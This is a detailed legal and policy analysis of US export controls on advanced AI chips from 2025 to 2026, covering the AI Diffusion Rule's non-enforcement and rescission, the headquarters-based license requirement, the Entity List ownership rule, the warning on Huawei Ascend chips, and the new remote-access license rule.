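BIS bound Nvidia through letters, without publishing a rule. In May 2025, by contrast, it announced that it would not enforce a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but left it in the regulations. That November, BIS formally suspended another rule, on companies owned by parties on the Entity List. Sellers could rely on the suspension much more safely than on the announcement.

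### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before it left office. Until then, sellers could ship advanced chips to most countries without a license. The rule required a license to ship the more powerful class of chips, 3A090.a, anywhere outside the United States, and used exceptions and quotas to sort buyers into three tiers.

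Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 close allies could go on buying almost freely, while buyers in D:5 countries still faced near-certain refusal. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts more than 120 countries in between. Each of these had an allocation of 790 million TPP to last from 2025 through 2027. Measured in H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900,

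or about 50,000 chips per country over three years. Small orders fell outside the allocation, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year. A large cloud company from an allied country could get a general authorization to build data centers abroad if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

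Nvidia was the most prominent company to oppose the rule, according to Kharon, a risk-research firm. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports that AI companies argued the rule would weaken American competitiveness and innovation, and that allied governments also objected. Firms had some time to make these arguments because they did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, or with some provisions until January 2026.

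### An announcement two days before the deadline

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It repeated much of the industry's criticism, writing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. BIS promised to rescind the rule through a Federal Register notice and to issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. It set no date for either. BIS also released guidance on other chip questions that day.

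BIS wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, but in a linked PDF, dated a day earlier, it wrote that it had "initiated" one. A reader of the web page could easily have thought that the rule was already gone. The difference came to light in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rule removed it.

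The announcement therefore stopped BIS from bringing cases but did not make unlicensed sales lawful. The law firm Pillsbury says companies were left to make "risk-based decisions". The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty for an export violation, so officials under the next president could in principle pursue a sale made in June 2025. Most firms would probably have thought that risk small for a sale to, for example, an Indian-owned data center in India.

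Senator Elizabeth Warren (D-MA) had asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, so that Congress can strike it down. Commerce replied that the announcement was only a first step toward rescission and a notice to the public of how BIS would use its discretion.

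GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet reviewable, but on May 12, 2026, it decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule. BIS had ordered its staff to disregard the AI Diffusion Rule entirely, without requesting comments or indicating that the order was provisional. GAO contrasted this with the Education Department's grace period for student-loan borrowers, who still owed their payments and accrued interest, and for whom penalties would resume after twelve months. BIS was acting as though the duties under the rule no longer existed. Commerce had also told GAO that its own decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which fits poorly with the claim that it was only managing its staff.

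GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, and Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected GAO's decision to have little practical effect beyond more confusion. But the decision was awkward for sellers, because if the policy could not take effect until Congress received it, the promise they had relied on for a year had never had legal effect.

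### The headquarters-based requirement

A more serious confusion was about a requirement that predates the AI Diffusion Rule. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip controls in October 2023, a Chinese company could still buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where they needed no license. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR closed that route on November 17 of that year. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, it required a license whenever the seller had "knowledge" that advanced chips were going to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement covered both tiers of chips, 3A090.a and the weaker 3A090.b.

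Exports to some countries outside D:5 already required a license because those countries were in groups D:1 or D:4. For these exports, BIS presumed approval for most buyers but denial for these Chinese-owned ones, as Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains.

In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for 3A090.a chips out of § 744.23 and into § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph with the new worldwide license requirement. Because that requirement covered every foreign sale of these chips, the regulations no longer needed a separate provision for Chinese-owned buyers. BIS left the requirement for 3A090.b chips where it was.

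In its announcement four months later, BIS did not mention this older requirement, which was now part of the AI Diffusion Rule. On one reading, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a license to buy moderately powerful chips but not the most powerful ones.

For a seller of 3A090.a chips to a buyer in Malaysia, the position changed as follows:

| Date and source | Buyer with a Chinese parent | Malaysian-owned buyer |
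|---|---|---|
| November 2023, rule | License needed if the seller knows of the parent | No license needed |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | License needed | License needed, except for small orders |
| May 2025, press statement | Unclear | BIS won't enforce the requirement |
| May 2026, guidance | License needed, whatever the seller knows | BIS won't enforce the requirement |
| November 2026, rule | License needed | License needed |

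### An order from Malaysia

Suppose that in March 2026 the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, from a distributor in Singapore. The distributor knows who the parent company is, and its lawyer has to decide whether the sale needs a US license.

She starts with the regulations in force. Section 742.6 requires a license for these servers in any foreign country. It would also require one for a Malaysian bank, since 800 chips at about 36,000 TPP each come to 28.8 million, just over the limit for small orders. BIS has announced that it doesn't enforce that requirement, so she can't settle the question from the text alone.

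Next she reads the press statement, in which BIS disowned the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole without discussing Chinese-owned buyers. Finally she finds the 2023 version of § 744.23, which would clearly have required a license for the sale, but the current version covers only the weaker chips.

She could argue for shipping a B200 without a license, because the license requirement now exists only in a paragraph that comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has said it will not enforce. The counterargument is that BIS said it dropped the rule because it burdened American innovation and insulted friendly countries, and neither reason has much to do with Chinese companies.

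A better argument against shipping is that BIS must still have been enforcing part of the worldwide paragraph. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the older license requirements for China into that paragraph, so if BIS had stopped enforcing all of it, a seller could have sent B200s to Shanghai without a license. Nobody can have believed this by March 2026, because in January BIS had relaxed its policy on license applications for China, which would have been pointless if none were needed. There was equally good reason to think that the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applied.

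A careful lawyer would probably have found that argument and advised against the sale. But the distributor has reasons to prefer the other reading. BIS presumes denial of license applications for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so applying would almost certainly lose the sale, perhaps to a competitor that didn't apply. The distributor could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the customer might not wait for one.

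The lawyer could not have learned much from BIS's plans for the rule either. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13. The government's published agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule but did not specify which.

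Nvidia had an easier time than the distributor in Singapore because it already knew from its letter that such sales needed a license, and the distributor had no way to see that letter.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on a Sunday that the license requirement for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau had remained in force throughout because it "predates the AI Diffusion Rule". The promise not to enforce § 742.6 applied only to other buyers, so the Malaysian order had needed a license.

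BIS described its 2025 announcement as covering only the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The word "new" leaves the 2023 duty outside the promise not to enforce. GAO had found no such limit three weeks earlier, when it described the announcement as an instruction not to enforce the rule. The parts of BIS's reply that GAO reported did not mention an exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

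The administration held that nothing had changed. A BIS spokesperson called the guidance a clarification of requirements "in place since 2023", and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

The 2023 text required a license only if the seller had knowledge of the Chinese parent. The later requirement in § 742.6 has no such condition, and Hogan Lovells warns that BIS could therefore bring cases on a strict-liability basis.

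Suppose the Malaysian buyer had hidden its Chinese parent behind local shareholders, and the distributor had checked the company registry and reasonably believed it was selling to a Malaysian firm. The sale would not have violated § 744.23 in 2024, but by 2026 it would have violated § 742.6. The result changed because BIS took the standard of liability from the 2025 rule that it had promised not to enforce, even though it justified the requirement by its origin in 2023.

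A seller facing a penalty for a sale made before the guidance could argue that BIS had given no fair warning. BIS could reply that its published regulations had required a license all along, and that a promise not to bring cases does not authorize shipments. The seller would have a stronger case if it had asked BIS questions and received no answer than if it had never asked.

BIS was more lenient with data centers, letting them continue to use and service their chips for the time being. Otherwise they might have violated General Prohibition 10 merely by running or repairing machines that a supplier had sold without a license. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define the "bona fide operators" to whom this leniency applied or explain how long it might last. An operator planning to repair its machines for five years therefore could not count on being allowed to do so.

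Sellers got no such reprieve, only the directions for voluntary self-disclosure. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* acknowledges that "industry-wide confusion" may have led to inadvertent violations, but warns that BIS's mention of self-disclosure may mean its investigators are paying closer attention. A seller with a doubtful sale therefore had to choose between reporting it to get a lower penalty and hoping that BIS would never find out. The firm advises companies to review recent sales and to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before shipping.

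### How many chips went through the gap?

There is little public evidence on this. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) summarizes Reuters' reporting. Before the guidance appeared, an unsigned, undated paper circulated in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". A source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese companies' foreign operations. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, considered the gap a real vulnerability and welcomed its closing, but complained that BIS had left another gap in the checks that chip foundries perform.

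If the estimate is right, the gap was large even compared with the 879,000 chips that BIS licensed for China itself. But the estimate comes from one anonymous person, and neither the paper nor McGuire's comment adds an independent count. Nvidia's letter is also some evidence against the estimate, since the company could not have claimed to be confused about its own sales. However, distributors and server makers, which handle a large share of Nvidia's chips, might have been confused.

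License records can't settle the matter, because a seller that thought it needed no license would not have applied for one. Counting the chips in Malaysian data centers would not settle it either, because Chinese companies could then lawfully rent computing power in other companies' data centers.

The guidance is perhaps the best evidence that some sales took place. BIS wrote that exporters had asked whether the requirement still applied, and it protected data centers that already had the chips. It would have had little need to do this if every seller had understood and obeyed the requirement. Sales could still have been anywhere from a few shipments to several hundred thousand chips.

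### The formal rescission

BIS finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule that also restricted remote access to chips. The interim final rule deleted the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations, the exceptions for allied countries and small orders, and the controls on model weights.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for companies that make advanced chips and computers, along with the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Companies had been unsure since May 2025 whether such parts of the Diffusion Rule still held. A promise not to enforce a rule is of little help to a firm that wants to use one of its permissions, so the doubt mattered most to a chipmaker shipping to a plant in a country where BIS had required licenses before 2025. The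 chipmaker could ship under the manufacturing exception if it was still valid, but needed a license if BIS had abandoned the exception along with the rest of the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the new rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That seems inconsistent with the May guidance, in which BIS told sellers to keep seeking licenses under a paragraph of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS would presumably answer that it was enforcing the 2023 duty, which happened to be in the 2025 paragraph. It now describes the duty as existing law, separate from the worldwide requirement that it rescinded.

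BIS could have done this much earlier. GAO's decision cites notice-and-comment procedures as steps toward a rescission, but BIS is exempt from them and skipped them in November. A short notice in May 2025 could have restored the old text of § 744.23 and § 742.6 within days. BIS had apparently not decided what should replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and it may not have wanted to restore provisions that it would soon rewrite. Because BIS waited, companies had to guess which parts of the rule still counted.

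The distributor in Singapore now faces a simpler but stricter rule, because BIS added a license requirement for five destinations, including Malaysia. A seller to Ireland must still find out whether its customer has a Chinese parent.

### The 50 percent ownership rule

The Entity List traditionally restricted sales to the organizations named on it, not to their legally separate subsidiaries. A seller had to make sure that a subsidiary wasn't buying for its listed parent, but the listing didn't otherwise restrict the sale. A listed company could therefore keep much of its business supplied by setting up new subsidiaries faster than BIS could list them.

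On September 30, 2025, BIS published an interim final rule that extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. BIS adds together the holdings of different listed parties, so if one owns 30 percent of a joint venture and another owns 25 percent, sales to the venture need a license, even though neither controls it alone.

The 50 percent ownership rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to many more companies without naming them, so sellers had to identify those companies themselves. Adding up ownership shares is simple, but finding out who owns a company is often difficult, especially when it has several layers of holding companies or keeps its shareholders private.

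BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, after a trade truce between the United States and China. The Federal Register notice was a "stay" of the rule's amendments to the regulations, which made the pause part of the law. A seller that supplied a 60-percent-owned subsidiary in March 2026 did not need a license on account of the ownership rule, so it did not have to rely on BIS's investigators, or those of a later president, choosing not to enforce it. The notice also specified what was paused and for how long, unlike the May 2025 announcement.

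However, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. BIS filed the notice late on the afternoon of Thursday, November 5, which gave companies one full working day to learn of the extension before the ownership rule would have come back into force on Monday.

The new date came from diplomacy between the United States and China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the truce, and China extended a concession of its own for the same two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), Beijing continued to suspend restrictions on American companies it had listed in April 2025, to carry out what the two governments agreed in their eighth round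 of trade talks. More than a year after issuing the ownership rule, BIS had still not considered the public comments on it and promised to do so in future rulemakings. A company trying to forecast the rule's return would have learned more from news of the talks than from the rulemaking record.

There is little public evidence of what firms did during the suspension. They had some reason to keep checking ownership, because the suspension was temporary from the start and building a screening system takes longer than the notice they could expect before the rule returned. Many large exporters already had such systems, because the Treasury Department applies a similar 50 percent test to its financial sanctions. A small distributor that had not needed to screen for sanctions had more to save by waiting to build one.

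Sellers of advanced AI chips probably gained less from the suspension than other exporters. They still had to trace each customer's ultimate parent to comply with the headquarters-based requirement, which covers a listed Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary anywhere in the world. For these chips, the ownership rule matters mainly in unusual cases, such as a joint venture in which two listed companies hold a combined majority but the largest shareholder is Malaysian. It matters far more for ordinary chips and equipment, which a seller can often ship to an unlisted Chinese company without a license.

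As of early December 2026, the suspension was due to end on January 10. If BIS does nothing, the restrictions return. A distributor that agrees in December to deliver ordinary networking chips in March, to a company half owned by a listed party, can't know whether the delivery will need a license. The distributor can at least write the January date into the contract and make delivery depend on what BIS does.

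## The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned companies against using Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance changed no regulation, but the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) that it "amounts to prohibitions" on both Americans and foreigners using, selling, financing or servicing the chips.

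### A prohibition that follows the goods

Most export controls apply to the person who ships an item. General Prohibition 10 applies to anyone who deals with the item, even just by buying, transporting or using it, and who knows that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. (BIS's footnote quoting the prohibition leaves out the words "has occurred", the part its argument depends on, though the main text includes them.)

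For years, BIS mostly applied the prohibition to companies that had reported their own mistakes, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* by Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department. A company that had shipped a machine abroad without a license, for example, could not repair it until BIS's enforcement office granted a waiver.

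BIS began using the prohibition more aggressively after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of the EAR, and the list grew to hundreds of planes. A mechanic who serviced a listed plane could then hardly deny knowing about the violation. Lichtenbaum sees the Ascend guidance as applying the same method to chips.

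The evidence is different, though. BIS listed particular aircraft because of particular flights, whereas it inferred a violation involving the chips from the way such chips are normally made.

### From a chip's origin to a presumed violation

The guidance covers any chip that meets the 3A090 parameters and comes from a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. According to BIS, such a chip was probably designed with American software, made with equipment derived from American technology, or both. Under the foreign direct product rules, the chip is then subject to the EAR even if it has never left China.

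BIS next considers how the chip was made. The designer sends files to a factory, which sends back finished chips. BIS sees a "high probability" that these transfers needed a license, even if both companies are in China. A further license requirement can apply if certain companies on the Entity List are involved, and Huawei has been on that list since 2019. BIS concludes that the design or production of the chip probably broke the rules unless the companies obtained the necessary licenses. It had firmer evidence for some Ascend chips, since Huawei had used an intermediary to obtain dies made in Taiwan.

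Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. By publishing its conclusion, BIS told readers that a violation was likely, so a reader who then uses an Ascend chip arguably does so knowing of a violation. The law firm Freshfields describes the guidance as, in effect, an is-informed letter to the whole industry.

BIS made one exception, promising not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyze or evaluate it, for instance through destructive testing. A laboratory can buy a 910C to cut it open, but the promise doesn't cover a startup that buys one to run a model.

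### What a buyer has to find out

BIS tells buyers to ask their supplier about two authorizations before doing anything with such a chip. One is for sending the production technology from the designer to the factory, and the other is for sending the chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier.

Suppose a hospital group in Thailand wants to buy a server with eight 910Cs from a local dealer. Neither of them helped design or make the chips. The dealer can ask Huawei whether it had the licenses but can't check the answer, because BIS's license records are confidential. If Huawei says it had none, the hospital has much stronger evidence of a violation than before. If Huawei doesn't reply, the presumption stands. The hospital could apply to BIS for permission, but Crowell & Moring point out that the existing license exceptions for advanced chips don't apply, because General Prohibition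 10 requires a separate waiver.

BIS could have spared buyers much of this trouble by checking its own records and stating whether it had ever licensed the production of the three chips, if the confidentiality law allowed that.

Companies that never handle an Ascend chip face a vaguer risk. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups they would treat most activities connected with these chips as raising an issue under General Prohibition 10. Examples included exporting any part that a third party will build into a server containing an Ascend chip, and updating software that supports the chip, which the officials would regard as servicing it.

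He finds the legal basis for this unclear, since a company that sells a power supply for a server is arguably not using or servicing the processor inside. He also urged BIS to put its interpretation and reasoning into an official document. A power-supply maker could have read everything BIS published and still missed what officials were saying in meetings.

### "Anywhere in the world"

In its first press release, BIS went further than the guidance and said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Japan Times reported that BIS replaced that sentence within days. The current version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says only that the guidance alerts industry to "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

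The revised wording states the law more accurately, because using a chip breaks General Prohibition 10 only if the user knows of a violation. But the change did not reduce the warning's geographic reach, because the guidance is still addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad". It also mentions imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges. A careful lawyer would have given the same advice before and after the edit.

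China's Commerce Ministry also thought that little had changed. In a statement summarized by MLex (2025), it called both versions of the guidance discriminatory and market-distorting, and accused Washington of undermining the trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva. *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, places the edit "during a spat with Beijing", which suggests that diplomacy motivated the change as much as legal accuracy did. A foreign buyer who compared the two versions could easily have concluded that BIS was backing down.

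### A multinational between two governments

On May 21, the ministry warned in turn that anyone who implemented the American restrictions or helped to enforce them risked breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). Article 12 of that law forbids carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organizations, and it lets the injured party sue for compensation. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* adds that officials can also summon a company and order it to change its conduct.

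A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary might have a contract to buy servers containing Ascend chips. If the subsidiary takes delivery, BIS could penalize it or restrict its access to American technology. If it cancels and cites the guidance, the supplier could sue it in a Chinese court. If the chips are too slow, it would be safer to give that as the reason for canceling.

Even asking the questions that BIS recommends might be risky. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese law does not define "assisting in implementation", so a compliance review or a contract clause prompted by the guidance might count. The law also has no waiver system, unlike the European Union's comparable statute. A company could argue in an American court that Chinese law had compelled it to use the chips, but judges would probably defer to the government once it invoked national security.

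China had rarely enforced Article 12. In the one publicly known case, a European company withheld nearly 100 million yuan from a Chinese shipbuilder that the US Treasury had sanctioned. The shipbuilder sued its customer in China, and the customer eventually got a Treasury license and paid. That solution depended on American permission, and an Ascend user would have to seek similar permission from BIS.

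The threat has become more credible since. CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026) describes rules from April and June 2026 that let the ministry investigate foreign companies for breaking off business with Chinese ones in violation of "normal market principles". It can bar offenders from trading with or investing in China. In May 2026, the ministry also issued its first order forbidding compliance with foreign sanctions, though it concerned Iranian oil, not chips.

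### Could BIS win a case?

Lichtenbaum thinks the guidance effectively settles the question of knowledge. On his reading, a company that deals in an Ascend chip may be liable if it can't show that BIS authorized the chip's production.

This probably overstates what guidance can do. An is-informed letter binds a company regardless of what the company knows, but General Prohibition 10 has no equivalent provision, so the guidance is only evidence of what a reader knew. It is strong evidence against a bank with export lawyers and much weaker evidence against a clinic in Cairo that has never heard of BIS. A Federal Register notice legally counts as notice to the people it affects, whether or not they read it, but a page on BIS's website does not.

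BIS would also have to show that the underlying violation occurred. Although it calls its conclusion a presumption, advisory guidance probably can't shift the burden of proof to the accused. For a Huawei chip, BIS might well succeed by showing that the factory used American equipment and that BIS has no record of a license. It would have a harder case against a user of chips from a Chinese designer that isn't on the Entity List, because it would have one fewer license requirement to rely on.

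A company could rebut the presumption by producing the licenses, by showing that the chip falls below the 3A090 thresholds, or by proving that no American technology went into its design or production. The last argument will become more plausible as Chinese factories replace American tools, but the buyer would need the factory's records to prove it. Crowell & Moring accept that companies can rebut the presumption but expect this to be difficult in practice.

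The warning does not seem to have come before a judge. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have brought a public case against anyone for using an Ascend chip. It also does not appear to have added to the three chips it named, although it called the list "illustrative" and promised to update it as needed. Huawei has since introduced the Ascend 950 family. The warning's general description would cover these chips if they meet the 3A090 parameters, but they are not on the list.

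### Did foreign buyers stay away?

The guidance has not stopped companies in China from using Ascend chips. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT model in one data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Under BIS's reasoning, this would probably be a large-scale violation.

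The guidance had its first apparent success abroad within a week. On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a national AI system running on 3,000 Ascend chips. After David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, publicized the plan as a Chinese advance, the minister's office promptly withdrew her remarks without explanation. Some Trump officials took this as proof that the guidance worked, according to TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*. But Malaysia was also responding to public pressure from the White House, and it is unclear whether there was any sale to stop, since Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips there.

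*Huawei seeks to export AI chips to Middle East and Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that Huawei next approached buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The company offered a couple of thousand processors, all of them the older 910B because it could not make enough 910Cs. It had still not completed a foreign sale by August 2026, according to TNW's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*.

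These buyers had good reasons to decline even without a legal warning. The two Gulf states had recently secured deals for more than a million chips from Nvidia and AMD. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, in a comparison cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei was offering these buyers an even weaker chip.

Limited supply explains why Huawei did not export on a large scale, but not why it exported nothing. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports a plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 output. The 3,000 chips in the Malaysian announcement would have been about 1 percent of the 2025 total. Huawei could have spared that many for a showcase customer, and it was offering batches of about that size. The lack of buyers must have had other causes, such as weak performance,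 the availability of Nvidia chips or American pressure. The guidance may have contributed, but there's no good way to measure how much.

By 2026, governments were showing more interest in Ascend chips. Huawei bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 of them, including at least 1,408 from the 950 series. The State Department responded by asking Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that the main technology deal went to Washington, though a few days later The Straits Times still listed Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring. If American officials had regarded the guidance as an effective ban, they would have had less need to seek a rival offer.

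Malaysia is a better test because in September 2026 its government was seriously considering the 910C, a chip that BIS had named. The chips would run a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep government data in the country, beyond the reach of American courts. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) also cites Huawei's steep discounts during a global memory shortage. According to TNW, American officials objected mainly that Huawei equipment might handle sensitive intelligence. Malaysia had not decided and was discussing a second tender in which Nvidia could compete.

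Washington also has more direct leverage over both countries. Sellers have needed a license to ship advanced American chips to Egypt since 2023 and to Malaysia since November 2026. A government that chooses Huawei may worry less about prosecution under General Prohibition 10 than about whether Washington will license its next Nvidia order.

Private multinationals may have been more cautious than governments, since they have compliance departments and more to lose from a penalty. But Chinese law gives them a strong reason not to say so, and it is hard to tell whether a company that doesn't use Ascend chips is avoiding them because of the warning or never wanted them.

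## Remote access to chips: from advisory opinions to a license rule

A Chinese company that wants faster chips than Huawei's can rent Nvidia chips in someone else's data center instead of buying them. It sends its data there over the internet and gets the results back. For almost eighteen years, BIS's position was that a company renting out computing power in this way exports nothing. That position came from an advisory opinion, a letter from one official to one company, written more than a decade before BIS's first rule on AI chips. The agency changed course in November 2026.

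### A service, not a shipment

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether the EAR covered cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's machines. BIS (2009) replied on January 13 that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to its customer, so the service is "not subject to the EAR".

Providers therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. A customer who exported the results of its computing would be responsible for that export, and the provider normally would not. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this logic slightly inconsistent with ordinary export law.

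BIS set some limits. A provider that sent its customer controlled software or unpublished manuals would be exporting them. Americans also needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

Even in 2009, BIS could also restrict remote access without calling it an export, by attaching the restriction to the hardware. Some computers had left the United States under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS said this bar still applied if a provider used the computers for an unregulated service. It exempted clouds that draw on many machines at once, because nobody can tell which one a customer is using.

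The agency repeated its reasoning five years later when asked about online stores whose customers use software on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, even when the users were foreign governments.

Lawyers described the opinions with varying degrees of caution. DeButts (2014) thought the latest opinion completed the guidance on how cloud companies could legally serve foreign users without export authorization. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) had pointed out that BIS addressed only a limited range of scenarios, and Morgan Lewis (2012) had reminded clients that an opinion applies only to the facts it discusses.

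### Renting what one could not buy

Renting chips gained an advantage over buying them once BIS restricted the chips themselves. From November 2023, a seller needed a license to supply H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. An Indonesian telecom company had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. BIS would almost certainly have refused a license to ship those chips to INF Tech in China.

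It is hard to tell how much of this business depended on the 2009 opinion. The EAR had no general license requirement for renting out chips, so a provider could have reached the same answer by reading the regulations. The opinion gave providers an official source for that reading, which they could show to a lender or a nervous board. BIS still listed the opinion on its website in May 2026.

Providers had some warning that the position might change. When BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, it said it was concerned about Chinese companies renting computing power and asked for comments on how to respond.

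### The policy statement of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, along with its announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule and its warning about Ascend chips, BIS published a policy statement on American chips used to train AI models. It named three activities that might need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, if the supplier knows that the provider will use them to train models for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau
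- putting chips that a provider already has to that use
- supporting such training in other ways, if the person doing so is American.

In each case, the person would need a license only if they also knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The controls on those purposes were already in the EAR, and BIS had warned cloud providers about weapons programs in 2009. BIS's view that training a model could count as contributing to them was new. BIS also explained how this applied to chips that had already arrived. Under the EAR, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in how an item is used within a foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. A provider in Jakarta could therefore need a license just to accept a new customer. This was technically compatible with the 2009 opinion, because the chips were subject to the EAR even though the service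 was not.

A provider could not tell from the statement which customers to refuse. Suppose a Chinese internet company offers to rent 2,000 H100s in Johor for six months to train a general-purpose language model. The finished model could write advertisements or summarize intercepted messages. The provider will never see the model, and the customer may not yet know who will use it. If the customer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, including the Chinese army.

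Whether that amounts to "awareness of a high probability" of a military-intelligence use depends on how suspicious the reader is of Chinese companies. A very suspicious reader would include every large Chinese model, which would make the statement close to a ban, while a literal reader would apply it to almost nobody, because few customers disclose that they work for an intelligence agency. BIS did not choose between these readings. It set no minimum size for a training cluster, and it discussed training models but not running finished ones, which can be just as useful to an intelligence agency.

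BIS's warning that it might add companies to the Entity List for such help was probably a bigger threat than a fine to a provider that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. The warning does not seem to have ended the rentals. The Jakarta arrangement became public six months later, and by 2026 the government had decided that it needed a rule.

### What § 744.24 requires

Since November 19, 2026, § 744.24 of the EAR has required a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the person doing so knows they are for a data center that gives companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. The location of the data center doesn't matter. Chips for a site in Norway with a Chinese customer need a license if the site provides enough computing power. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new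 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead reported that the restrictions apply to data centers in embargoed countries.

Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers nearly everything in 3A090 and 4A090, except separately sold high-bandwidth memory. It also covers related software and technology. A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the control by building American chips into a larger product, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS will review license applications case by case.

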